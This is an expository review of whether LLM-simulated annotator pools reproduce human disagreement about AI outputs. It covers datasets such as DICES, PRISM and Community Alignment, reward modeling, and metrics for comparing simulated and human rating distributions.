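# Can simulated annotator pools reproduce human disagreement about AI outputs?

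## Simulated raters and why their disagreement matters

Developers depend on people's judgments to train and test language models. Raters (many papers call them annotators) mark a model's reply as safe or unsafe, score it on a scale, or pick the better of two replies. A simulated rater is a language model that does this job in a person's place, and a simulated pool is a set of these raters that stands in for a group of people. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes language models as an increasingly common substitute for human raters. For some purposes, the substitutes only need to agree with people on average, but that is not enough when a developer needs to know how people disagree with one another.

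DICES is a set of chatbot conversations that a Google-led team collected to study differing views of safety. In one, a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 American raters judged this unsafe, 35 judged it safe and 8 were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Age and gender made less difference (55% of Gen Z raters against 67% of those in Gen X or older, and 61% of women against 55% of men).

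Suppose 104 simulated raters judged the same reply. If all of them called it unsafe, the pool would match the human majority but miss the spread, which is how much raters differ on one item. A pool could also reproduce the human split of 61, 35 and 8 exactly but miss the group difference, because its simulated Black and White raters answered alike. Even a pool that got both right on this conversation might fail across conversations. A person who finds this reply unsafe probably objects to other jokes about racial violence too. If each simulated answer is drawn independently, the pool loses this connection between one rater's judgments, called their joint structure.

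Human raters don't disagree only because their values differ, though. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three causes of disagreement: raters misread the task, the safety policy is vague, or raters hold different views of harm. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on rater disagreement, cites a finding that people answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A simulated pool could therefore match the amount of human disagreement by adding random errors, which are the part of that disagreement developers care about least.

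### From choices to a reward model

One standard way to train a chatbot on ratings is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, and then train the chatbot to write replies that get high numbers. Another common method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot on raters' choices without a separate reward model, and the reward is implicit in the chatbot's own probabilities. The data are usually choices between two replies to the same prompt. Scores on a scale can also be used, by counting the reply with the higher score as the winner.

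The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that the rater picks A is 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Training starts from arbitrary rewards and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) train reward models this way on two of the human datasets that appear below.

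Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 80 always choose A while 20 always choose B. The total penalty is smallest when the formula gives 0.8, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). The difference would be the same if all 100 raters were mildly undecided and each chose A four times in five, so we can't tell from the fitted rewards whether a minority firmly prefers B or everyone is unsure. A chatbot trained toward the highest reward will tend to write A for everybody, including the 20 people who always choose B.

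Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, which usually includes who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. This rule reflects how many people prefer an option, but not how much it matters to them. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income users, who would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If, for illustration, 80% of users each gain 1 unit when the chatbot leaves the grant out and 20% each lose 10, the average user is 1.2 units worse off, yet leaving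 it out wins the vote by 80 to 20.

A pluralistic reward model represents the preferences of several groups or individuals instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets this out as an aim for the field. It distinguishes models that present the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), models that a user can steer toward a given perspective (steerable pluralism), and models that give each answer about as often as a stated population would (distributional pluralism). For rewards, it proposes a jury in which each member has a separate reward function and an explicit rule combines their scores into one.

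The rule for combining jurors' scores can change which reply wins. Suppose four of five jurors score a reply at 4 and the fifth scores it at 1, while all five give a blander reply a 3. The divisive reply wins on the average, 3.4 to 3, but the bland one wins, 3 to 1, if only the lowest score counts. Comparing the rules this way requires each juror's separate scores, which are no longer available once training has merged the jurors.

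A jury needs data that identify which rater made each choice. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) builds a simple jury by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each user's choices. That takes many choices per person, and Sorensen and colleagues name the amount of data as the main limitation of the jury approach. They suggest reducing it by grouping people by characteristics such as nationality. Trying to recover groups of raters after discarding their identities works badly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the hidden types among raters, and that rankings of three or more replies are necessary. A simulated pool can supply any number of choices from any number of identified raters, but the resulting rewards will represent the differences the simulation produced, whether or not human raters differ in the same ways.

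### Ways of building a simulated pool

The simplest pool is one model that answers the same question many times. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so a model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 will answer "unsafe" in about 60 of 100 runs. These runs don't represent raters of any particular age or race, and nothing connects the seventeenth answer on one conversation with the seventeenth on the next. Using a different model for each simulated rater makes that rater more consistent across conversations, but limits the pool to the number of distinct models. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) expanded this approach to 13 simulated raters by varying the prompts as well as the models, and reversed a quarter of the choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

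Persona prompting tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman in her thirties who lives in the United States and has a college degree. Survey researchers use the same method to generate answers for imaginary respondents and call it silicon sampling. With DICES, one could write a prompt to match the demographics of each of the 104 human raters. Two raters of the same age group, race, gender and education would then get identical prompts, so their simulated answers could differ only through random sampling. Some researchers therefore add an invented biography, with a job, a family, a faith and perhaps some opinions, as in the PERSONA test bed for pluralistic alignment. This makes the prompts differ, but because the people are invented, one can check the simulated raters only as a group.

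A model can also simulate a rater from a real person's record, such as an interview, survey answers or earlier ratings. Researchers can then hold back some of each person's judgments and compare them with the simulated ones, but someone has to recruit those people first. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a similar method in reward modeling, which infers a new person's reward function from a small number of that person's choices.

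The type of model used to simulate raters also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and please users, often with a reward model of the kind described above. Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that current alignment methods can narrow a model's range of answers relative to the population's. Their argument is theoretical. Training to predict text pushes a model to give each answer about as often as the writers of its training text did, but training for reward does not. Base models are harder to use because they do not reliably follow a request to play a rater, so researchers usually have to phrase the task as a document for the model to continue.

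The most obvious reason to build simulated raters is cost. Dubois and colleagues put the price of their simulated choices at $6 per 1,000 outputs, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for tasks that took 70 minutes on average. That comes to nearly £16,000 before any other expense, and they collected the data over a month. A simulated pool can finish in hours, and developers who change the training method can put the same questions to the same raters again. They can do this only while the model remains available, and Sorensen and colleagues found that OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 models they wanted to compare.

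Simulation could also help represent people who seldom appear in rater pools. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that give both the demographics and the geographic background of raters, and found eight among 1,062 candidate records. Of the 252 DICES raters whom Homan and colleagues studied, 10 identified as Indigenous. This scarcity makes simulation appealing, but it also leaves few human ratings to check the simulation against.

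### The human ratings that serve as a yardstick

Three datasets recur in work on this question. DICES comes in two parts, named for their numbers of conversations.

| Dataset | Human raters | What they judged | Ratings per item | Demographic fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 in the US, 104 after quality checks | Safety of a chatbot's last reply | 123 (104 after checks) | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, education |
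| DICES-990 | 173 in the US and India | Safety of a chatbot's last reply | 60–70 | Country, age, gender, race or ethnicity, education |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Replies in 8,011 conversations with 21 models, scored 1–100 | 1 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons, from choices of the best of four replies | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education |

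DICES-350 is the best suited to measuring disagreement, because every rater judged every conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and race, so that groups could be compared on identical items. The data show how widely ratings vary, how groups differ and, because each person rated all 350 conversations, how one person's judgments relate across conversations. *AltRA-Test* (2026) divides the DICES-350 raters into 13 demographic groups to test language models as judges. In DICES-990, each rater saw only some of the conversations, so raters can still be compared on the conversations they share, but each person's record has gaps.

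Measuring disagreement reliably takes more raters than the three to five per item that most projects use. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), a report of a lecture by Lora Aroyo, the full pool of raters split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on about 20% of 350 conversations. With fewer than 20 raters, the apparent share rose to around 40% or more, because small samples often look evenly divided by chance.

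Splitting 104 raters into groups leaves few in each. In the lynching conversation, the gap between Black and White raters is 34 percentage points with a standard error of about 13 or 14, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation as an illustration, so it may not be typical. The scoring rule adds noise too, because a DICES-350 rater answers 16 safety questions about each reply and a single "yes" makes the overall rating unsafe. A rater who mistakenly ticked "yes" on 1% of questions, independently each time, would mark about 15% of harmless replies unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 careless raters, but acknowledge that separating sincere differences from rater error needs more work.

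PRISM has far more varied raters, but it cannot measure disagreement on a shared item because each conversation was rated only by the participant who had it. Participants wrote their own prompts, received up to four replies from different models, and scored them with a slider that hid the number. If one participant scores a reply about abortion at 90 and another scores a different reply at 30, the gap may reflect the people, the prompts or the replies. Researchers can still use PRISM to see how one person ranks several replies and to test whether a simulated version of that person ranks them the same way.

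*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset built partly to fill this gap. Its raters overlap on opening prompts that the researchers supplied, but wrote their own prompts after the first turn. Ten raters are enough to show that a prompt divides people, but too few to measure the split precisely. If half the population prefers a given reply, the share in a sample of ten has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for a sample of 104. The dataset has more data on each rater than PRISM does, with a median of 67 comparisons compared with 19.

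Zhang and colleagues also changed how the replies were generated, because raters can only disagree over differences they are shown. If every candidate reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, the ratings can't show that a religious rater would have preferred a spiritual one. In their tests on everyday prompts, independently sampled sets of four replies included one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a single model to write four replies with diverse values raised that to 60%, and they used this method for most of the opening replies in Community Alignment. PRISM's opening replies were sampled independently, so its raters may have agreed partly because the replies were so similar.

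## What it means to reproduce disagreement

Suppose a rater scores how harmful a chatbot's reply is on a scale from 1 to 5 and gives it a 5. Several things went into that 5, and a simulated pool can get some of them right and others wrong. Statisticians write a rating as a sum of parts:

rating = overall mean + item + severity + group + group-by-item + rater-by-item + noise

Suppose the mean over all raters and replies is 3.0. This reply is worse than most, which adds 0.8 (item). The rater marks everything harshly, which adds 0.3 (severity). People in her demographic group give slightly higher ratings than others overall, which adds 0.1 (group), and they object to this reply in particular, which adds 0.4 (group-by-item). She minds it a little less than the rest of her group, which subtracts 0.2 (rater-by-item). The remaining 0.6 is noise. Perhaps she was tired or skimmed the reply. On another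 day the noise might have been −0.4, and she would have given the same reply a 4 instead of a 5.

If the parts vary independently, their variances add up to the variance of all the ratings:

V(rating) = V(item) + V(severity) + V(group) + V(group-by-item) + V(rater-by-item) + V(noise)

Everyone who rates a reply shares its item part, so the spread on a single item comes from the other five.

Differences between raters can account for much more of the variance than differences between items. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen to go with sentences. Differences in how high the raters scored overall made up 29% of the variance from raters and items, and differences in how each rater responded to particular items made up another 23%. The items themselves made up 7%, and 33% was residual. The ratings were meant to measure differences between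 the models, which accounted for 0.7% of the total variation. These shares are rough because there were only three raters, and dropping one rater changed the top-ranked model in two cases out of three.

Separating rater-by-item differences from noise requires the same person to rate the same item at least twice, as *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* explains for musical taste. With only one rating each, someone who dislikes a reply looks the same as someone who clicked the wrong button. A rater's severity is hard to interpret even with repeated ratings. In an example from *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, one person rates three pictures 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 5, 6 and 7. They agree on the order, but the second person may like all three more or may just use the top of the scale. *Idiosyncratic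 and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore counts only the rater-by-item part as evidence of personal taste.

A pluralistic reward model doesn't need all the parts. It ranks replies to the same prompt, and whatever a rater adds equally to every reply cancels out when we subtract one score from another:

rating of A − rating of B = difference in item + difference in group-by-item + difference in rater-by-item + difference in noise

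The overall mean, severity and the general group effect are gone. The reward model should keep the item part, which everyone shares, and the group-by-item and rater-by-item parts, which reflect differences in the replies people want. Severity matters again when a score decides something by itself, such as whether to block a reply, because a strict rater would block more. It also matters if a developer combines jurors' scores by taking the lowest, since the harshest juror would then decide most cases.

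A simulation that leaves out the noise in a person's choices can distort the fitted rewards, even though noise isn't a preference. If someone chooses one output over another 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a modest difference in reward between the two. If the simulated person makes that choice every time, the fitted difference grows without limit.

### How much disagreement follows demographic lines

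Persona prompting relies mostly on the group and group-by-item parts, so it helps to know how large these are in human ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, reanalysed ten datasets in which people rated short texts for toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities. They predicted each rating from the rater's characteristics, with a separate baseline for each text. Their summary reports that these characteristics explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance, though their table includes one further task at only 0.5%. The 10.6% comes from toxicity ratings where the characteristics included raters' attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so demographics alone would explain no more than that. In a survey of the 2012 US presidential vote, the same kinds of variables explained 72%.

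These percentages are shares of all the variance, including the part that arises because some texts are ruder than others. We want the share of the disagreement among people who read the same text. Removing the variance between texts from Hu and Collier's figures raises the share to roughly 1% to 15%, depending on the dataset, which is still small.

Their regression also gives each characteristic a single effect across all texts, so it captures the group part but misses the group-by-item part. If women objected more than men to half the texts and less to the other half, the regression could find no effect of gender. In DICES, Homan and colleagues found that ratings across the whole collection didn't clearly vary by race once they accounted for other characteristics, yet Black and White raters were 34 percentage points apart on the lynching conversation.

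Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of effect in *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 user requests from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the regression also included combinations of traits. Race had no significant effect by itself, but it changed how heavily raters weighed harm to children. Li and colleagues describe these effects of traits on particular kinds of request as small too. Group-by-item differences therefore exist, and may be large on a few items, but these results don't suggest that they make up most of the disagreement.

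This limits what persona prompting can reproduce. Suppose a pool's raters differ only in their demographic profiles, and each profile always gives the same answer. If the pool reproduces the real differences between groups, it will have at most a small fraction of the spread of human answers, and it can reach the full spread only by exaggerating those differences. A pool can match both only if raters with the same profile also differ from one another, as people do.

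### How consistent one rater is

Some of the unexplained variance is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 cases in PRISM in which a person scored the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart on the 100-point scale. In these cases the average gap was 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54.

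The researchers classed the greeting as one of 25 "non-attitudes", where the person probably had no preference and gave a number because the task required one. They classed the Kanye answer as one of 14 "constructed preferences", where people make up their minds on the spot and may notice something different each time. A noncommittal answer, for example, can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Most of the remaining cases looked like carelessness, such as a rating of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt.

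The 44 cases show how large the swings can be, but not how common they are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having a gap of at least 15 points. They also found gaps that large in 20% of 683 closely matching pairs, but in about half of those the two replies weren't identical. PRISM participants also saw up to four replies at once, so the same greeting may have scored 10 beside a better reply and 100 beside three worse ones.

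*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has a cleaner, though very small, test. Ten people came back after three days and compared the same pairs of replies again, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If everyone has a real preference and goes against it at random at a fixed rate, 68% agreement means people follow their preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A simulation that always predicted each person's real preference would then match only 80% of their recorded choices.

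Inconsistent raters also shift the majority verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each PluriHarms rater gave to similar requests. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, a rater's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

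Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the 13-point gap. If so, developers who filter out inconsistent raters before using the ratings as a target might remove people with a real but more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models, but it does change the result for simulation. A pool that matched the majority of all 100 raters on every request would be wrong on nearly one in five when compared with the filtered group.

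The way researchers ask the question also adds variation. A rater who finds both "safe" and "unsafe" defensible must usually pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models this forced choice separately from rater error and from real differences in interpretation.

Disagreement can still reflect consistent differences between people, rather than mostly noise. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people judged emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions. The researchers randomly split each person's scenarios into two halves, and the person's pattern of ratings in one half correlated at 0.66 with their pattern in the other. The correlation stayed at 0.66 after the researchers subtracted each person's average rating, so it didn't come from some people giving higher or lower ratings overall.

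### Six tests of a simulated pool

A developer can ask a simulated pool to match people in six increasingly demanding ways.

| Test | What should match | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean rating of each item | Correlation between human and simulated means |
| Spread | How much raters differ on each item | Variance ratio, variance correlation |
| Full distribution | The share of raters who give each answer | Total variation, earth mover's distance |
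| Group differences | How far groups differ on the same items | Gaps between group ratings, Cohen's kappa |
| Joint structure | How one rater's answers go together | Correlations between items |
| Individual | A particular person's answers | Accuracy or correlation on held-back ratings |

Correlation is a lenient test of whether a pool matches people's average ratings. If people's mean ratings of three replies are 2, 3 and 4 and the pool's are 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although the pool rates every reply one point too high. The average gap between the two sets of ratings is therefore worth reporting as well.

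The variance ratio measures spread by dividing the simulated variance on an item by the human variance, so 1 means the variances match and 0 means all the simulated raters agree. With yes-or-no answers, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. Variance correlation measures whether the pool disagrees most on the items where people disagree most. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, show how this correlation can mislead. Suppose 40% of people object to one item and 50% to another, while 10% and 20% of the simulated raters do. The variance rises from 0.24 to 0.25 among people and from 0.09 to 0.16 in the pool, so the correlation is perfect even though the variance ratios are only 0.38 and 0.64.

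*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) uses both measures, comparing the size of the standard deviations and then correlating them across tweets. A developer who wants to send contested replies to human reviewers mainly needs the correlation, while one who wants to know how contested a reply is needs the ratio. If 20% of people object to a reply but 80% of the simulated pool does, the variance is 0.16 in both groups, so neither measure detects that the pool's majority is on the wrong side.

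Comparing the full distributions catches that error. Total variation adds up the gaps between the human and simulated shares for each answer and halves the sum:

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … )

For yes-or-no answers this is simply the gap between the two shares, 60 percentage points in the last example. It ignores the order of the answers, though. If all the people choose 1 on a five-point scale, a pool that always chooses 2 and a pool that always chooses 5 both have a total variation of 1. Earth mover's distance takes the order into account, and comes to 1 for the first pool and 4 for the second. For a scale with K points, the formula is

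EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P₍K−1₎ − Q₍K−1₎|

where P₁ is the share of people who answer 1, P₂ is the share who answer 1 or 2, and so on, and each Q is the same share in the pool.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tests whether demographic prompts bring models closer to the groups named in the prompts. In one example from the paper, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment mocking religious old men who pass laws about women's bodies.

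| Raters | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we convert the scale to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, both groups have a mean of 0.375. A pool of simulated women who answered exactly like the men would therefore pass a test of averages, even though the women's variance is 11 times the men's. The earth mover's distance between the groups is 1.0 step on the original scale. To turn the men's answers into the women's, two of the four men must move one step, from 2 to 1, and one must move two steps, from 3 to 5, for an average of one step per man.

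Occhipinti and colleagues convert the distance to a score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by the largest possible distance, here 4, and subtracting the result from 1. The men would score 0.75 as a simulation of the women. A score of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because a pool that always answers 3 can never score below 0.5, however people answer.

### Groups, patterns and persons

The direct check on group differences is to compare the gap between simulated groups with the gap between human groups. If simulated Black and White raters called the lynching reply unsafe 60% and 46% of the time, the simulation would get the order right but reproduce only 14 of the 34 points that separate the human groups. Occhipinti and colleagues do something similar with mean ratings. They calculate how far each group departs from all raters and how far a demographic prompt moves the model, and the two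 distances should be equal.

Cohen's kappa measures how often two groups agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose we compare the groups' majority answers on 100 conversations, and they agree on 80. If each group calls half the conversations unsafe, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.6. The simulated groups should then also have a kappa near 0.6. A kappa of 1 would mean that the simulation had erased the difference between the groups. But kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If each group calls only 10% of conversations unsafe, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of −0.11. Xu and Jurgens add that agreement measures such as kappa do not distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable raters, so the same kappa can come from groups with different values or from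 groups that answer carelessly.

A pool can lose joint structure even if the number of raters who object to each reply stays about the same. For example, two pools of 100 raters might judge the same ten replies, with about 50 raters in each pool objecting to each reply. In the first pool, the same 50 people object every time, while in the second, each rater flips a coin for each reply.

| | Same half always objects | Independent coin flips |
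|---|---|---|
| Share objecting to each reply | 50% | about 50% |
| Variance on each reply | 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Correlation between any two replies | 1 | about 0 |
| Raters who object to all ten or none | 100% | about 0.2% |

Apart from small chance differences, the pools get the same result on every test of the average, the spread and the full distribution, but they describe very different populations. If a chatbot gives all ten replies, half the people in the first pool object to every reply and the other half to none, while nearly everyone in the second objects to some replies and not others. A developer could look for two groups with different preferences in the first pool but would find no preferences in the second.

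Raters in the first pool differ only in severity, though, which cancels when a reward model compares two replies. A third pool is more useful for reward modeling. Half its raters object to replies 1 to 5 and accept 6 to 10, and the other half do the reverse. The split is again 50/50 on every reply, and every rater objects exactly five times, so all are equally severe. The two camps show up in the correlations between replies, which are 1 within each set of five and −1 between the sets. To test a simulation, researchers calculate these correlations for every pair of items, both in people and in the simulated pool, and compare the results. This requires many raters who judged the same items. With the 104 raters of DICES-350, two unrelated items will often show a correlation of about 0.1 or −0.1 by chance.

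In the last test, the simulation must predict a person's held-back ratings better than guessing the average answer for everyone would, or it has captured nothing about the individual. A simulation can do well on this test and still get the spread of answers wrong. If every rater has a 60% chance of calling a reply unsafe, the best guess for each is "unsafe", and a pool made of best guesses is unanimous where people split 60 to 40. To reproduce the split, the simulation has to draw answers at random with the right probabilities, which makes it wrong about more individuals.

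### Small samples and the human ceiling

Human ratings come from a sample of people, so even a perfect simulator can appear inaccurate. Suppose exactly half of a population would call a reply unsafe. Among four randomly chosen people, the share who call it unsafe will differ from 50% by 19 percentage points on average. A simulator that correctly predicts 50% will therefore have an average measured error of 19 points.

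Small samples can also make a worse simulator score better. Suppose 70% of a population objects to a reply, and we have one person's rating. A perfect simulator, which gives 70% objecting, will have a total variation distance of 0.3 from that rating if the person objects and 0.7 if not, or 0.42 on average. A simulator that has everybody object will average 0.30, which is a better score. With 104 people, the perfect simulator averages about 0.04, while the other still averages 0.30.

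Comparisons between groups are affected most, because some groups have fewer raters. Occhipinti and colleagues used texts with about six ratings each, often only one of them from a Black or Asian rater. A single rating puts the whole reference distribution on one answer, which is harder to match than a distribution over several. The researchers therefore repeated their comparisons 20 times, each time randomly choosing one rating per group for each text, and many of the apparent gaps between groups shrank.

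When applied to a sample of four raters, the usual formula for the variance of a complete population underestimates the variance by 25% on average, so a perfect pool would seem to disagree a third more than people do. Dividing by one less than the number of raters fixes this. Noise in the human ratings has the opposite effect, making a pool seem to disagree too little. If 30% of the human variance on an item is noise, a pool that reproduces only people's stable views should have a variance ratio of 0.7. Whether 0.7 is a failure depends on whether the developer wants the people's preferences or a realistic copy of one round of rating.

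A human ceiling shows how much error to expect from sampling alone. Researchers randomly divide the human raters into two halves, use one half to predict the other, and score the prediction with the same measure they use for the simulation. They repeat this many times and average the results. With 104 raters and a reply that divides people evenly, the two halves of 52 will differ by about 8 percentage points on average. A simulated pool of 52 that misses by 8 points therefore does as well as real people, while one that misses by 20 does worse.

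The comparison should use equal numbers of raters, because a simulator can beat the human "ceiling" just by having more of them. A perfect simulator with thousands of raters would have almost no sampling error of its own and would differ from a half containing 52 people by only 5.5 points. Another large sample of people could beat the ceiling in the same way, so the name is slightly misleading.

Each test needs its own ceiling, based on how well people agree with each other, and these ceilings can differ widely. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings of pictures from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, but the ratings of two individuals correlated at only 0.40 on average. A simulated pool whose averages correlate at 0.90 with the human averages therefore matches them less well than a second group of people would, while a simulated rater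 whose ratings correlate at 0.40 with a real person's matches that person as well as another human rater typically does.

How closely a simulation can match a particular person's ratings is limited by how consistently that person rates. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.62 with their own ratings in a second round and at 0.37 with other people's. A simulation has to correlate above 0.37 with the person's ratings to show that it captures something personal. It could reach 0.62 if it were as inconsistent as the person, or about 0.79, the square root of 0.62, if it reproduced the person's stable view without any noise. For judgments of the faces' gender, the correlations were 0.87 with people's own ratings and 0.79 with other people's, which leaves much less individual difference to simulate.

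## What survey simulations have shown

Most of the evidence on simulated people comes from opinion surveys. Pollsters have already asked thousands of people the same questions and recorded their backgrounds, so a researcher can describe each respondent to a model, ask it those questions and compare its answers with the respondent's.

### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling and proposed a standard for it, which they called algorithmic fidelity. A model has it to the degree that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in its answers mirror those in particular human groups. They assumed that a model contains many distributions of answers, and that a suitable description of a person brings out the distribution for that person's group. They set four criteria:

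- **Social science Turing test:** people cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- **Backward continuity:** people who read the answers can infer the attitudes and background in the description.
- **Forward continuity:** the answers follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
- **Pattern correspondence:** the answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

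Argyle and colleagues asked for repeated support for their criteria across datasets, measures and groups, but set no numerical thresholds. None of the criteria explicitly requires simulated respondents to differ from one another as much as people do.

"Out of One, Many" prompted GPT-3, a base model from 2020, with short first-person descriptions of real survey respondents. In the first study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as the respondents had done. Other people then judged the lists without knowing who or what had written them. These judges attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's lists, compared with 33% expected by chance.

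The second study simulated presidential votes in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the human respondents. In 2016 GPT-3's figure was 43.2% and the human figure was 47.7%. In 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training data ended, they were 47.2% and 41.2%. When the researchers counted the likelier candidate as each simulated respondent's vote, it matched the real person's vote in 85% to 89% of cases. The descriptions of respondents given to GPT-3 included party and ideology, which predict most people's votes. The match was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents who leaned toward neither party.

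In the third study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to eleven survey questions and had it supply a twelfth. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, to measure how strongly the answers went together. The simulated values were very close to the human ones, averaging 0.026 lower. But each simulated value paired a simulated answer with a real one, so the study didn't test whether two simulated answers from the same respondent go together as real ones do. The researchers also didn't expect a simulated respondent to match the person it was based on.

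### The first replies

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on many more topics. It compared their answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. Agreement was scored by earth mover's distance, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match. Without a persona, the models agreed with the public on most topics about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Training on human feedback seemed to make the match worse. One such model, text-davinci-003, put approval of Joe Biden above 99%.

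Santurkar and colleagues tried three kinds of persona prompt: an earlier survey answer that revealed group membership, a short biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to the group's, but none of the groups that the models had represented badly became well represented.

The scores need careful interpretation because scattered answers do well on this measure. Suppose people split 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% over four ordered answers. A model that picks at random would score 0.90, while one that always gives the second answer would score 0.77. This may partly explain why an early base model called ada scored 0.79 to 0.82 with groups from very conservative to very liberal, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 to 0.72.

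In 2023, political scientists returned to the American election surveys with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They had it answer as each of 7,530 respondents 30 times, rating feelings toward groups such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans from 0 to 100. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, but the simulated answers varied too little. As a result, the simulated data implied that a survey would need only 33 people to detect a change in partisan hostility, while the human data implied about 300.

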